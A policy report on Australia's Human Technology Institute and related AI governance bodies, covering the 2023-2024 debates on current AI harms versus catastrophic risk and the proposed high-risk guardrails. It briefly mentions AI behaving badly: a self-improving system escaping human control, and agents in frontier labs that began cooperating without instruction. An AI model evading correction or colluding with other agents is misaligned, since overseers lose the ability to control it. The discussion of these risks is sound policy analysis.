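# The Human Technology Institute among Australian AI governance and AI safety organisations

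## The Human Technology Institute and the other organisations

The Human Technology Institute (HTI) is a research and policy institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). Edward Santow, a human rights lawyer, and Nicholas Davis founded it in 2022 to work on how companies and governments build, use and regulate artificial intelligence. HTI judges AI largely by how it affects people's rights, such as whether a system discriminates and whether people can contest its decisions.

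HTI is one of a few Australian organisations that have tried to shape the country's AI policy since 2023. Gradient Institute is a non-profit that does technical research. Data61 is the data and AI arm of CSIRO, the national science agency. The National AI Centre is a government office that advises businesses. Good Ancestors, a charity concerned with the long-term future, helps organise the Australians for AI Safety campaign. They differ over how much weight policy should give to the harms AI already causes and to the chance of a disaster of unprecedented scale.

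Current harms are injuries that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful automated decisions and intrusive surveillance. The best-known Australian case is Robodebt, a federal scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits, the averaging produced an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which the person had no earnings and had rightly claimed support. The government then demanded money back and left the person to disprove the debt. In 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt raised in this way was unlawful, and a royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023. Robodebt used simple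 arithmetic and no machine learning, so it is an AI case only in a loose sense. But it has the features that people who work on current harms look for, which are identifiable victims, a public body that deployed the system, and existing law that the body broke.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to very large-scale loss of life or social breakdown. Existential risk is the extreme case of extinction or permanent collapse. Either could result from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on Australia's cyber security strategy, gives the example of a system designed to improve its own capabilities that changes its code until humans can no longer understand or control it. These risks have no claimant or court record, so the evidence has to come from tests on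 existing models, forecasts and expert judgement. Compensation afterwards would be of little use. People who work on catastrophic risk therefore tend to focus on the developer, who builds the model, and on the time before release, whereas Robodebt directs attention to the deployer, who puts a system to use. The two subjects have since moved closer together. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, quoted the assistant minister Andrew Charlton's warning that powerful models "are already doing things their creators never intended".

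### From the Human Rights Commission to UTS

Santow came to AI through a harm that was already happening. In a speech at HTI's launch, Santow (2022) recalled a boy seeking help from the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a human rights not-for-profit that Santow ran at the time, because police kept approaching him at school, in the street and at home in the middle of the night. More children came, some as young as 12. New South Wales Police had put them on a list called the Suspect Target Management Plan, which by Santow's account was drawn up with an algorithm trained on the state's criminal justice database. More than half of the children on the list were Aboriginal, in a state where Indigenous people were less than 3% of the population. The account comes from an advocate involved in the case, but it shows where the institute's idea of AI risk comes from.

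Santow became Australia's Human Rights Commissioner in July 2016. From 2018 to 2021, the Australian Human Rights Commission ran a technology project with UTS as a major partner. UTS academics reviewed drafts of the final report, and Verity Firth, a senior UTS executive, sat on the expert reference group. According to iTnews' *Outgoing human rights commissioner takes UTS AI ethics gig*, the Commission recommended a temporary ban on facial recognition in "high-risk" government decisions, legislation on biometric technology, and a human rights impact assessment before anyone used an AI system to make decisions. UTS's *Human rights and artificial intelligence* describes the recommendations as central to later reforms, including privacy rules on automated decisions and mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, though this claim deserves some caution because UTS is assessing the influence of its own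 project.

In September 2021 Santow moved to UTS as industry professor of responsible technology. The job was mostly education at first, with leadership training for executives and courses for sectors exposed to AI, such as financial services. Ed Husic, then the federal Minister for Industry and Science, launched HTI before 180 guests on 18 October 2022. Davis, the co-founder, was known for work on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a label for the current wave of digital and biological technologies. The statistician Sally Cripps joined within weeks of the launch as director of technology. According to UTS (2022), Cripps thought conventional AI methods built on big data were "totally inadequate" for complex social problems, and planned to develop tools that explain their results and show how uncertain they are. Santow, Davis and Cripps are still directors.

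UTS's *Our team* describes three labs at the institute: a Skills Lab that teaches organisations to buy, implement and oversee AI, a Tools Lab that builds practical tools for evaluating it, and a Policy Lab that works on new law. HTI relies on outside partners as well as the university. At the launch, UTS (2022) thanked three "advisory partners" for significant contributions in resources and expertise: the consultancy KPMG Australia, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and the software company Atlassian. Project partners included Microsoft, LexisNexis Pacific, Transport for NSW and the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body. UTS did not say how much each gave. Several of these firms sell AI or advise the companies that buy it, which is a reason to read HTI's positions with their interests in mind. This does not show that the partners set those positions, and software vendors are unlikely to welcome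 some of what HTI asks for.

One early product was HTI's model law on facial recognition, published in September 2022, which took up the Commission's call for legislation. It would require anyone who develops or deploys the technology to first assess the risk that the particular use poses to human rights, and the legal duties would increase with the risk. A phone that checks its owner's face would therefore be subject to lighter rules than a camera that searches a crowd.

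The AI Corporate Governance Program deals with companies' own conduct. HTI has published a report on the program's first three years, and UTS also lists a guide to the basic questions an organisation should settle when designing its AI governance. HTI has also produced a practical guide to involving workers in decisions about designing and deploying AI, reasoning that workers have knowledge of their jobs that an algorithm lacks. In a piece published by UTS, it argued that the law must protect workers from harmful surveillance technology. On government services, UTS records that in late 2023 HTI commented on the government's response to the Robodebt royal commission and proposed legal guardrails for digital identity in New South Wales. All of this work concerns technology that employers, companies and agencies can already buy, and none of it addresses loss of control.

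### The other organisations

Gradient Institute is a company and a registered charity. CSIRO's Data61, the insurer IAG and the University of Sydney announced it in December 2018, and MINT Lab's *Gradient Institute* describes the three as its joint funders in the early years. Gradient Institute now names only IAG and the university as foundation members. Later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR), which leads Australian AI policy, paid for a report on the risks of AI agents that work together, and Google's philanthropic arm paid for training for not-for-profits. In 2023 the technology studio Cadent donated money for a doctoral student's three-month project on AI safety, according to Scoop's *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* (2023).

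Gradient does technical research and explains it to policymakers, regulators, and large deployers such as banks and insurers. It began with the ethics of automated decisions, and its interests have since widened considerably. In 2025 it worked with the UK AI Security Institute on ways to detect a model's capabilities before they appear in use, and ran webinars for more than 140 not-for-profits. In the *2025 Impact Report*, its chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, places this work "at a deliberate distance from lobbying". That description is generous, because by its own account Gradient had argued "formally and repeatedly" since 2023 for a government AI safety institute, although it has no AI product to sell and no shareholders.

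Data61 is part of CSIRO, a statutory agency funded by federal money and research contracts, and has no separate legal existence. Data61 does research for government, industry and other scientists. In one joint safety exercise, it worked with Gradient, DISR and the UK institute to develop methods for measuring the cyber security capabilities of large AI models. The exercise was run through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced AI. It is hard to assign to either kind of danger, because a bank that wants to know today what such a model could do to its systems needs the same measurements as anyone worried about an attack on a whole country's infrastructure.

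The National AI Centre began inside CSIRO in 2021 and, as CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved* confirms, moved to DISR on 1 July 2024. It is now part of a government department and funded from the federal budget. iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) reported $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" centre and a new advisory body. The government later abandoned the advisory body, as Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported. The centre offers businesses, especially small and medium firms, guidance through recommended practices, policy templates and a network on responsible AI. Its first director, Stela Solar, came from Microsoft, as Brandon How noted in *Gig guide*, and so did Lee Hickin, whom the government later chose to run it. Because an office inside a department does not campaign against its minister,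 the centre's priorities have to be inferred from the guidance it issues.

The charity Good Ancestors was formerly called Good Ancestors Policy. In a submission to a New South Wales inquiry, it said that it was "dedicated to reducing existential risk" and to improving humanity's long-term future (Good Ancestors Policy, 2023). By 2025 its standard description still mentioned the long-term future but no longer mentioned existential risk. This seems to be a change in presentation, since the charity was putting about 80% of its effort into AI safety around that time. In the 2023 submission, it also departed from a case-by-case approach by asking the state to add a "second axis" to its assessments, for the risk in an AI system itself, apart from any particular use.

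Good Ancestors' largest documented grants are from Open Philanthropy, an American funder with a programme on the risks of advanced AI. The funder's *Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* records two, worth $582,000 over two years. In an appeal for donations, Good Ancestors said that it did not want more than half of its income to come from one donor, and that the UK AI Security Institute had also paid for research on new AI risks. The appeal describes an "inside game" of direct work with ministers, advisers and officials, and an "outside game" of work with the media and allies, who now include church groups and unions. Greg Sadler, the chief executive, spent 15 years in the public service and sits on the board or advisory board of several charities. One is Effective Altruism Australia, part of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most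 good.

Good Ancestors also surveyed 64 experts in 2025 about five AI threats. Over 93% rated the government's measures against loss of control as inadequate. The experts' median estimate of the damage if loss of control happened was "catastrophic", which the survey defined as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or $20 billion in costs. They thought the most likely threats were AI agents that make mistakes or fabricate results, and people who remove the safeguards from openly released models. A poll of 64 people by an advocacy group is weak evidence of how probable a disaster is, but better evidence that specialists saw a gap in Australian policy.

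Australians for AI Safety is a campaign, and there is no sign that it has research staff of its own. It first appeared in 2023 with an open letter to Husic. It addresses politicians and voters, mainly through joint letters, press releases and, at the 2025 federal election, a scorecard of candidates' positions. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* states that the charity Good Ancestors led coordination of the election campaign, and describes the signature and scorecard software as the charity's own. Sadler, the charity's chief executive, is also the campaign's coordinator and, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, its spokesperson. The signatories are independent people, and more than 40 experts signed a 2024 submission to the Senate. But a position that both the campaign and Good Ancestors take should not count as agreement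 between two organisations.

### Documented links

Several of these bodies share people. Cripps was a research director at Data61 before joining HTI. Simpson-Young was Data61's director of engineering and design before leading Gradient, as Defence Connect's *New Australian institute aims to create ethically aware AI* notes. Gradient has seats on two of HTI's expert reference groups, including one on AI policy and regulation. Santow and Gradient have both served on the New South Wales Government's AI Review Committee, though not necessarily at the same time.

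In early 2024, Husic named 12 people to a temporary Artificial Intelligence Expert Group, the most visible appointment shared by the organisations. The group was to advise the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) on transparency, testing and accountability, and on options for guardrails in high-risk settings. DISR's *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) lists Santow and Simpson-Young among the members, along with CSIRO's chief scientist, Bronwyn Fox, and Toby Walsh, a professor with a role at Data61. Nobody on the list came from Good Ancestors. The group first met on 2 February, and its term ran only to 30 June. On joining, Santow said that people's "basic rights and dignity" should be the primary focus in designing, using and regulating AI. UTS (2024) also reported a call for the government to hear from people outside the group, since reform was "never just the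 domain of technical experts".

Shared work is easier to trace than shared funding. The National AI Centre hired Gradient in July 2025 to help write its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which the government released that October as advice for all businesses. The more detailed of its two main documents builds on the 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard, to which Data61, HTI and Gradient all contributed. Gradient also wrote a paper with Good Ancestors as part of its case for a safety institute. A directory listing is much weaker evidence of a connection. The centre's directory of Australian AI organisations listed HTI when the centre was still at CSIRO, but CSIRO stated that inclusion was not an endorsement.

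HTI has one partner with a declared interest in extreme risks, the Minderoo Foundation. The foundation employs a "Head of Existential Threats", who joined three ministers at the AI roundtable it held at Parliament House in May 2026. The foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026) shows that Davis facilitated the meeting and Santow took part. Neither Gradient nor Good Ancestors was on the list of attendees. These documents show no common funder, exchange of staff or advisory seat linking HTI and Good Ancestors. The closest they come to a connection is through Gradient, which has worked with both.

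## 2023: whether government should plan for catastrophic risks

On 1 June 2023, DISR published a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, with 20 questions for the public. Its aim was to find "potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape", as quoted in *Mind the Gap* (2023) by the law firm Cornwalls. The department asked where transparency matters most, whether regulation should be risk-based (with stricter duties where the possible harm is greater), and whether such rules should be voluntary or compulsory. In its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, Reset Tech Australia told the department to avoid voluntary models.

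According to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), the paper's concept of high risk covered effects that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", which could describe a catastrophe. The two examples were surgical robots and AI that makes real-time decisions in self-driving cars, where the people in danger are patients and road users. Security was outside the paper's scope.

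The omission of larger dangers was conspicuous because, two days earlier, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

### The open letter

In July, before submissions closed, Australians for AI Safety published its letter to Husic. The signatories asked the government to recognise catastrophic and existential risks and address them alongside known harms, work on international agreements, and support AI safety research in Australian universities. The campaign's press release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, describes the signatories as individuals and organisations from across Australian AI expertise, but names only Richard Dazeley, a professor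 of artificial intelligence at Deakin University. He said AI laboratories should be more open and nobody should release more advanced systems until there are tools to analyse and monitor them.

Sadler, speaking for the campaign, complained that Husic kept ignoring catastrophic harm and had dismissed it as "darkly negative". Sadler quoted only those two words, without a date or setting, so it is hard to tell whether Husic was rejecting the risk or objecting to the tone of the debate. Husic had told the ABC that the era of self-regulation was over, so he was not against regulation. Bridget Loughhead, who had attended a forum in Melbourne, was disappointed that a 42-page paper left out "the main thing people are talking about".

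Sadler also quoted the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, who had said on 12 June that the world must take the warnings seriously. Guterres was repeating the concerns of AI developers and scientists, so the quotation showed that the campaign had a prominent supporter but added no new evidence.

### Gradient Institute's two objections

Gradient Institute also thought that the department had left something out, but it first objected that the proposed risk-based approach did not match controls to the particular dangers of each application. For example, a surgical robot and a program that ranks job applicants might both count as high risk, but the robot needs tests of whether it cuts in the right place, while the program needs checks for discrimination. If both get the same duties because they share a tier, some duties will be useless and some dangers will remain.

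The other objection was that the department neither acknowledged nor addressed new risks to public safety from frontier models. These models are hard to place in tiers because their developers do not know every way people will use them. The Australian Government recorded a similar concern from other respondents, that a risk-based framework would miss unpredictable risks, particularly from frontier models, but it also found general agreement that some kind of risk-based approach was appropriate.

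Gradient therefore proposed treating applications and frontier models separately. For applications, the government should make sure regulators apply existing law, explain how it applies and update it where AI creates new risks. For frontier models, it should invest in standards and ways of checking compliance, press for international agreements and then implement them in Australia. Gradient also wanted a government body with technical expertise to help regulators, advise ministers and create, and possibly enforce, rules for frontier development.

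### What HTI asked for

On applications, HTI largely agreed with Gradient. Its submission of 9 August, *Department of Industry, Science and Resources Discussion Paper* (Davis, Farthing and Santow, 2023), recommended technology-neutral law as the default. The Trivago case shows how such law can apply to an algorithm without an AI statute. The hotel-comparison site's algorithm gave significant weight to booking sites that paid it the highest fees. The Federal Court found that Trivago had misled its customers, who had overpaid by $38 million, and the company had to pay $44.7 million in penalties.

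HTI made six recommendations. It said the government should write a national regulatory strategy, take stock of the reforms that earlier inquiries proposed, and look for gaps in the law where AI presents a serious risk of harm. It also said the government should appoint an independent AI Commissioner, develop an assurance framework for private companies, and pass an Australian AI Act to support the other reforms without copying the European Union's text. In the stocktake, HTI wanted the government to prioritise laws that protect people against "immediate harm arising from AI".

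The submission does not mention catastrophic risk, existential risk or frontier models. It discusses the large models behind chatbots in connection with privacy, copyright and consumer law. HTI wanted regulators to judge risk by the likely effect on people's legal rights and on Australia's democratic system. Its example of a severe risk was racial discrimination in a home loan application, which it contrasted with unwanted advertising for a soft drink.

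HTI's method does allow for rare disasters. It said that a severe but unlikely risk should still count as serious, and it wanted the commissioner to watch for new dangers. It also accepted that some technologies need their own laws and gave nuclear technology as the most obvious case, but its AI example was facial recognition. HTI told the department that it had no settled view on some of the questions, so its silence on catastrophe is weak evidence of what its staff thought about it.

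HTI differed most clearly from Gradient on who should carry the duties. It said that regulation should generally target the people and organisations responsible for a system's decisions, not the technology itself. It based this partly on Robodebt, where many of the problems arose in the interaction between the computer system and the officials who used it. That is a good reason to regulate a welfare agency, but it is less helpful with a model that could give dangerous assistance to anyone who asks, because there may be no responsible agency between the model and the person who misuses it. HTI wanted developers to share responsibility, but it proposed no separate regime for the most capable models.

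HTI took the same position in its public comments. The Human Technology Institute (2023) published a transcript of a 2 June webinar in which Sophie Farthing, the head of its Policy Lab, called the extinction statement "pretty alarming" and then turned to HTI's new report on how companies govern AI. Davis credited the report's lead author, Lauren Solomon, with separating harm from risk. A harm happens to a person or a group and is often irreversible, whereas a risk may be financial, far in the future and borne by an organisation. Davis warned that careless talk of risk can "take away the human being". Critics of the extinction statement had a similar worry, but Davis was discussing how company directors think about AI.

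The report gave HTI a practical reason to start with companies. In its survey of 268 people, about two-thirds of those whose organisations used AI said they had no system for governing it. Some of the country's biggest corporations simply recorded the risks in a spreadsheet. In the longer transcript, the Human Technology Institute's *Recording* (2023), Davis also warned against hurried legislation, saying that "knee jerk" reactions to each new development would produce poor and conflicting policy. Davis favoured appointing a commissioner to give guidance, rather than creating a new regulatory authority.

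In an August article republished by the University of Technology Sydney (2023), Santow, Davis and Farthing asked why technology companies had suddenly begun to demand regulation. They thought these demands rested on the unstated premise that no law yet applied to AI, which they called "plain wrong". They were suspicious of the industry's motives but allowed that the change of heart might be genuine. HTI staff are not known to have argued that talk of extinction distracts from current harms.

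### The distraction argument

Other Australian academics did make that argument. Tim Miller, then co-director of the University of Melbourne's Centre of AI and Digital Ethics, told Information Age (2023) that it was "ridiculous" to put AI on the same level as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Miller considered a superintelligent system with its own goals "speculative", and pointed out that the harms of existing AI fall mostly on poor people and people of colour. Miller also thought companies had a commercial motive to exaggerate, because suggesting that a product might outsmart humanity makes it more attractive to buyers. Matt Duckham, a professor of geospatial sciences, called the technology "just statistical models of word frequencies" in RMIT University's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*.

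The technical part of this case is weaker now. Gradient has since described AI agents inside frontier laboratories that developers had built to work alone, but that found each other and began to cooperate without instruction. Critics can no longer dismiss the danger by saying that the systems only predict words, though this behaviour does not make extinction likely. The point about commercial motive is stronger, at least as a reason to distrust Altman. But it does not explain why university researchers signed, and a company can have a selfish reason to give a true warning.

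In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue AI, but thought other AI risks were just as important and much more urgent. They wrote that a "rogue human" with AI could probably do whatever a rogue system might do, and do it much earlier. A government that accepted this would still prepare for very large harms, but would begin with misuse.

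Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University who had signed the extinction statement, replied in the same Information Age article that the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that AI was "completely unregulated". HTI's staff would presumably have objected that consumer, privacy and discrimination law already applied. Goldstein's point is more persuasive as a claim about timing, because those laws mostly operate after someone has been harmed. He wanted authorities to monitor models for dangerous abilities such as hacking computers or deceiving users. The Australian Government later conceded that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent harm by AI.

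Good Ancestors Policy made the fullest case for early preparation, in its submission to the New South Wales inquiry that October. It cited a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, along with advice on acquiring them. The exercise does not show that any of the students could have made a pathogen. The charity also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who estimated that a typical laboratory advance takes five years to come within reach of undergraduates and 12 or 13 to reach people with few skills. If he is right, governments have some time to prepare, but it is limited.

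Some of the charity's proposals would be worth adopting even if its fears about AI are exaggerated. For example, it wanted the federal government to use an existing import permit scheme to make laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA. Other proposals were far more burdensome. It asked the government to keep out new frontier models unless their developers could show, through research into how the models work, that unpredictable behaviour was highly unlikely. Probably no developer could have done so in 2023. Jenna Ong, a community organiser whom the campaign quoted in July, supported "common-sense mitigations just in case", but that principle does little to help a government choose between a modest precaution and a ban.

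The campaigners also denied that anyone had to choose between current and future harms. In its federal submission, which it summarised in *Safe and Responsible AI*, Good Ancestors Policy asked the government to address misinformation and algorithmic bias as well as rogue AI, and to make sure people harmed by AI have access to justice. In New South Wales it called for restrictions on apps that generate fake nude images of real people, and argued that delay on present risks would leave the state more vulnerable to later ones. These demands were compatible in principle, but a minister and a small department might not have time for all of them.

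### The evidence about attention

Blake Richards and three other AI researchers described a plausible mechanism in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, arguing that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. *AI and the falling sky*, a 2024 article in the Journal of Medical Ethics, makes a similar case about fairness and other immediate concerns. But alarm about one danger of a technology could also make people more interested in the others.

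*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) broke the distraction argument into steps. The argument requires that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate the policy debate, or turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future, and that these effects leave people already harmed by AI worse off. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction caused this, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

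Events in 2023 do not show that current harms received less attention. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" also rose after the spring. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extreme dangers and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness.

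This evidence cannot show what would have happened without the extinction statement. ChatGPT had already raised interest in almost every AI topic, and funding for work on current harms, or searches about them, might have risen further without the statement. Foundations often decide on grants months ahead. Search data cannot measure how officials spend their time. The policies and grants are also American or British.

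There is less Australian evidence, but it does not suggest that talk of extinction displaced other concerns. Molitorisz (2023), a lecturer in law at UTS and not a member of HTI, thought that Europe's rules on privacy and online platforms hardly looked excessive beside an "extinction risk". In *Just like banking, the AI revolution needs to be regulated*, the finance journalist Alan Kohler (2023) was unsure whether the warning was sincere, but used it to argue for regulating AI as strictly as banks. He also reported Davis's view that most of the necessary laws existed and needed updating and enforcing. More recently, The Ethics Centre, a Sydney not-for-profit, has made the opposite complaint, that society barely takes loss of control seriously compared with climate change.

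In its January 2024 response, the government listed work on privacy, online safety and misinformation, and acknowledged a need to consider specific obligations for frontier and general-purpose models. This gave some recognition to a subject the campaigners and Gradient thought the department had missed. The government's immediate priority was still mandatory safeguards for AI in high-risk settings, and it had not yet decided what "high-risk" meant.

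## 2024: what should count as high-risk AI

The government proposed a definition of high-risk AI on 5 September 2024, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, and gave the public four weeks to comment. The paper also proposed ten legal duties, called mandatory guardrails, for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The government wanted duties that apply before an injury happens because lawsuits are slow and expensive, and because most respondents to its 2023 consultation thought voluntary principles were no longer enough.

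A company that built or used high-risk AI would have to publish an account of who is responsible for it, manage its risks, look after its data, test it before release, monitor it afterwards, and keep it under human oversight. The company would also have to tell people when AI affects them, let them challenge the result, share information with other firms in the supply chain, and keep records. It would need a conformity assessment, a formal check that it had done all of this. The government had not decided whether to add these duties to existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law, or create a single AI Act.

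For systems with known or foreseeable uses, the government proposed six principles for judging risk. Under the first five, an organisation would consider the possible effects on human rights, a person's health or safety, a person's legal position, groups, and the country's economy, society, environment and rule of law. Under the sixth, it would consider how severe and widespread those effects might be. A program that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would count as high risk, while one that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

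General-purpose AI (GPAI) needed different treatment because a model with many possible uses has risks that nobody can list in advance. The government proposed to apply the guardrails to all such models, but elsewhere it described the category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models and asked whether to set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 calculations in training. A rule for all GPAI would cover a small model that runs on a laptop, while a rule based on computing power would not.

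The government now gave "catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation" as a reason for preventive rules, but thought there was too little research to judge how likely or severe loss of control might be. Most of its detailed examples were current harms, such as biased recruitment software, a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, and deepfake pornography.

Santow's and Simpson-Young's seats on the temporary AI Expert Group gave HTI and Gradient Institute some influence on the proposal before its public release. *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), from ADM+S, a research centre with three members in the group, credits the group with leading the work. Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024) mentions only consultation.

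### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

On the same day, the National AI Centre released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). It also has ten guardrails, which any organisation can adopt whatever the risk of its systems. The first nine closely match the proposed legal duties. The tenth replaces conformity assessments with advice to consult the people a system affects, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. The centre hoped firms would use the standard to prepare for legislation.

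The first version is mainly for deployers, who had told the centre that they needed the most help. The centre left detailed guidance for developers to a later version. In one example, a fictional manufacturer uses cameras to detect hazards on the factory floor. Before testing, the company decides that the system must detect more than 90% of hazards, keep false alarms below 30% of all alarms, and understand at least 90% of spoken commands across different accents. In tests, the system raises too many false alarms, and workers from multicultural backgrounds report problems with the voice recognition. The company gets better data for the cameras and buys a different voice model. Later it brings in new machinery that was missing from the training data, and several near misses follow. Setting pass marks before testing is sensible for a system with one job, but much harder for a model that can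 do thousands of things.

In the acknowledgements, the centre thanks Data61, HTI and Gradient together for "extensive knowledge, experience and expertise", without explaining who did what. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *Australia must seize the momentum for AI reform* (2024), HTI, with support from KPMG and Gilbert + Tobin, concentrated on giving the guardrails a "human-centred approach", which includes safety, human rights, inclusion and public trust. Gradient Institute reported only that its team had input. Data61's share is the least clear. InnovationAus' *CSIRO teams with UTS on AI safety standard* reported at least a dozen roundtables in the first two months, but CSIRO housed both Data61 and the National AI Centre at the time. The centre did not thank Good Ancestors.

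The later *Guidance for AI Adoption* updated the standard and reduced the ten guardrails to six practices. CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)* names Data61's Privacy Technology Group as a contributor to the update, and the National AI Centre again thanked HTI in *Recognising our contributors*.

### HTI's definition of harm

HTI replied to the guardrails proposal on 4 October. Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, still thought that AI should be regulated mainly through technology-neutral law. They took no position on whether the government had the right mix of general and AI-specific law. Assuming it would go ahead, they preferred a framework law or an AI Act, because reforming one area at a time would leave gaps. Santow was one of the four authors, so HTI was partly commenting on a proposal its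 own co-director had helped to shape.

The submission's main criticism was that "risk of harm" has no settled legal meaning. HTI wanted to define it through Australia's obligations under international human rights law. Australia has no federal human rights act, but the Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011 already identifies the rights that Parliament must consider, and the new law could use the same list. A company would consider whether its system might violate a right such as privacy, equality or health, and could consult decades of legal decisions about what those rights mean. Those decisions give this approach an advantage over inventing a definition. The approach also directs attention to harms that lawyers already know how to describe.

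For rights that can give way to other interests, HTI relied on the proportionality test. Under this test, a limit on a right must have a legitimate purpose, and evidence must show that it is likely to achieve that purpose. The limit must also be necessary, which depends on whether a less intrusive method is available, how serious the interference is, what safeguards exist, and whether some groups would suffer more than others. HTI noted that absolute rights, in which it included the right to life, cannot be balanced in this way.

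HTI then expanded the government's six principles into a matrix of eight factors. It added the setting in which an organisation uses the system and the system's potential benefits, and widened the health and safety factor to include financial loss and property damage. No single factor would determine whether a system counts as high-risk.

HTI used two hypothetical tools to show why the setting alone is a poor guide to risk. One manages stationery for hospital staff and has no effect on patients. The other matches supermarket customers' faces to their social media profiles and builds a database of their shopping habits without permission. HTI gave its conclusions in a few lines, so most entries below are inferences from its definitions.

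| HTI's factor | Hospital stationery tool | Supermarket face-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Setting that is generally high risk | Yes, healthcare | Retail is not, though biometric identification is |
| Likely impact on human rights | None apparent | Serious loss of privacy |
| Risk to health, safety, money or property | Very small | Some, for example after a data leak |
| Legal or similarly significant effect on a person | None | Depends on how the shop uses the profiles |
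| Risk to groups or to collective cultural rights | None apparent | Higher error rates for women with darker skin |
| Risk to the economy, society, environment, rule of law or democracy | None apparent | Possible, if such surveillance spreads |
| Public benefits | A small saving | Mostly commercial |
| Severity, extent and likelihood | Minor and unlikely | Many people, and near certain |
| **HTI's conclusion** | **Low risk** | **Probably high risk** |

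The supermarket would also struggle to meet the proportionality test. Even if marketing is a legitimate purpose and the database would serve it, a loyalty scheme that customers choose to join could achieve much the same result with less intrusion.

The examples are a good argument against a list of sectors, but a weaker one against the lists the government was considering. The government's summary of European and Canadian law had a separate entry for biometric systems, which would probably include the supermarket's tool. The healthcare entry covered systems that determine people's access to services, so it would probably exclude the stationery example. HTI argued more persuasively that companies could stay off a list by misdescribing how they use a system. It was willing to keep the government's list as one factor, and wanted to add administrative decisions by government, a category that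 includes Robodebt.

### Who decides, and who pays

Organisations would judge for themselves whether their systems were high risk. HTI accepted this as a starting point but expected mistakes even from conscientious firms. It recommended letting developers and deployers ask an independent authority, such as a regulator, to review their assessments. A firm that has wrongly called its system low risk has little reason to ask, so a voluntary review would mostly help firms that are already careful. HTI said review could be compulsory in some cases, such as weapons. For the conformity assessments, it wanted outside auditors to certify most high-risk systems and regulators to certify the riskiest. It cited a New York City law on hiring algorithms, under which companies had avoided the audits or withheld poor results.

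The government proposed to treat defence and national security separately, as the United States and the European Union do. HTI opposed a blanket exemption because defence and security agencies use some of the most dangerous systems, including autonomous weapons and intrusive surveillance. It wanted agencies to apply to an independent body for each exception, much as police apply for a warrant. Australian work safety law already has limited exceptions of this kind. For example, the military need not report a death immediately during overseas operations, but most of its other duties still apply. On this point, HTI's human rights approach would have controlled very dangerous AI more tightly than the government intended.

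HTI also proposed a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is legally liable for its effects. If a bank's software wrongly refused someone a loan, the customer could pursue the bank without first working out which company in the supply chain had made the error. The bank could shift liability to the developer only by showing that the developer was responsible. The rule is clearly appealing after Robodebt, when the government left individuals to disprove their own debts. Like HTI's 2023 proposals, it does little about people who misuse chatbots.

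People who already had a legal claim could use a breach of the guardrails to support it. HTI had reservations about letting people sue over a breach alone, since they might not have suffered any harm that a court could compensate. This limit is reasonable for a loan, but it means only a regulator could act against a dangerous model before it injured anyone.

### A model with no fixed use

HTI did not apply its factors to a general-purpose model, so the test below is the author's own. Suppose anyone can use the model through a website, for tasks its developer did not choose. The factor about settings cannot be applied, because the model has no setting until someone uses it. The factor about legal effects is not much help either, since a pandemic is not a decision about anyone's entitlements.

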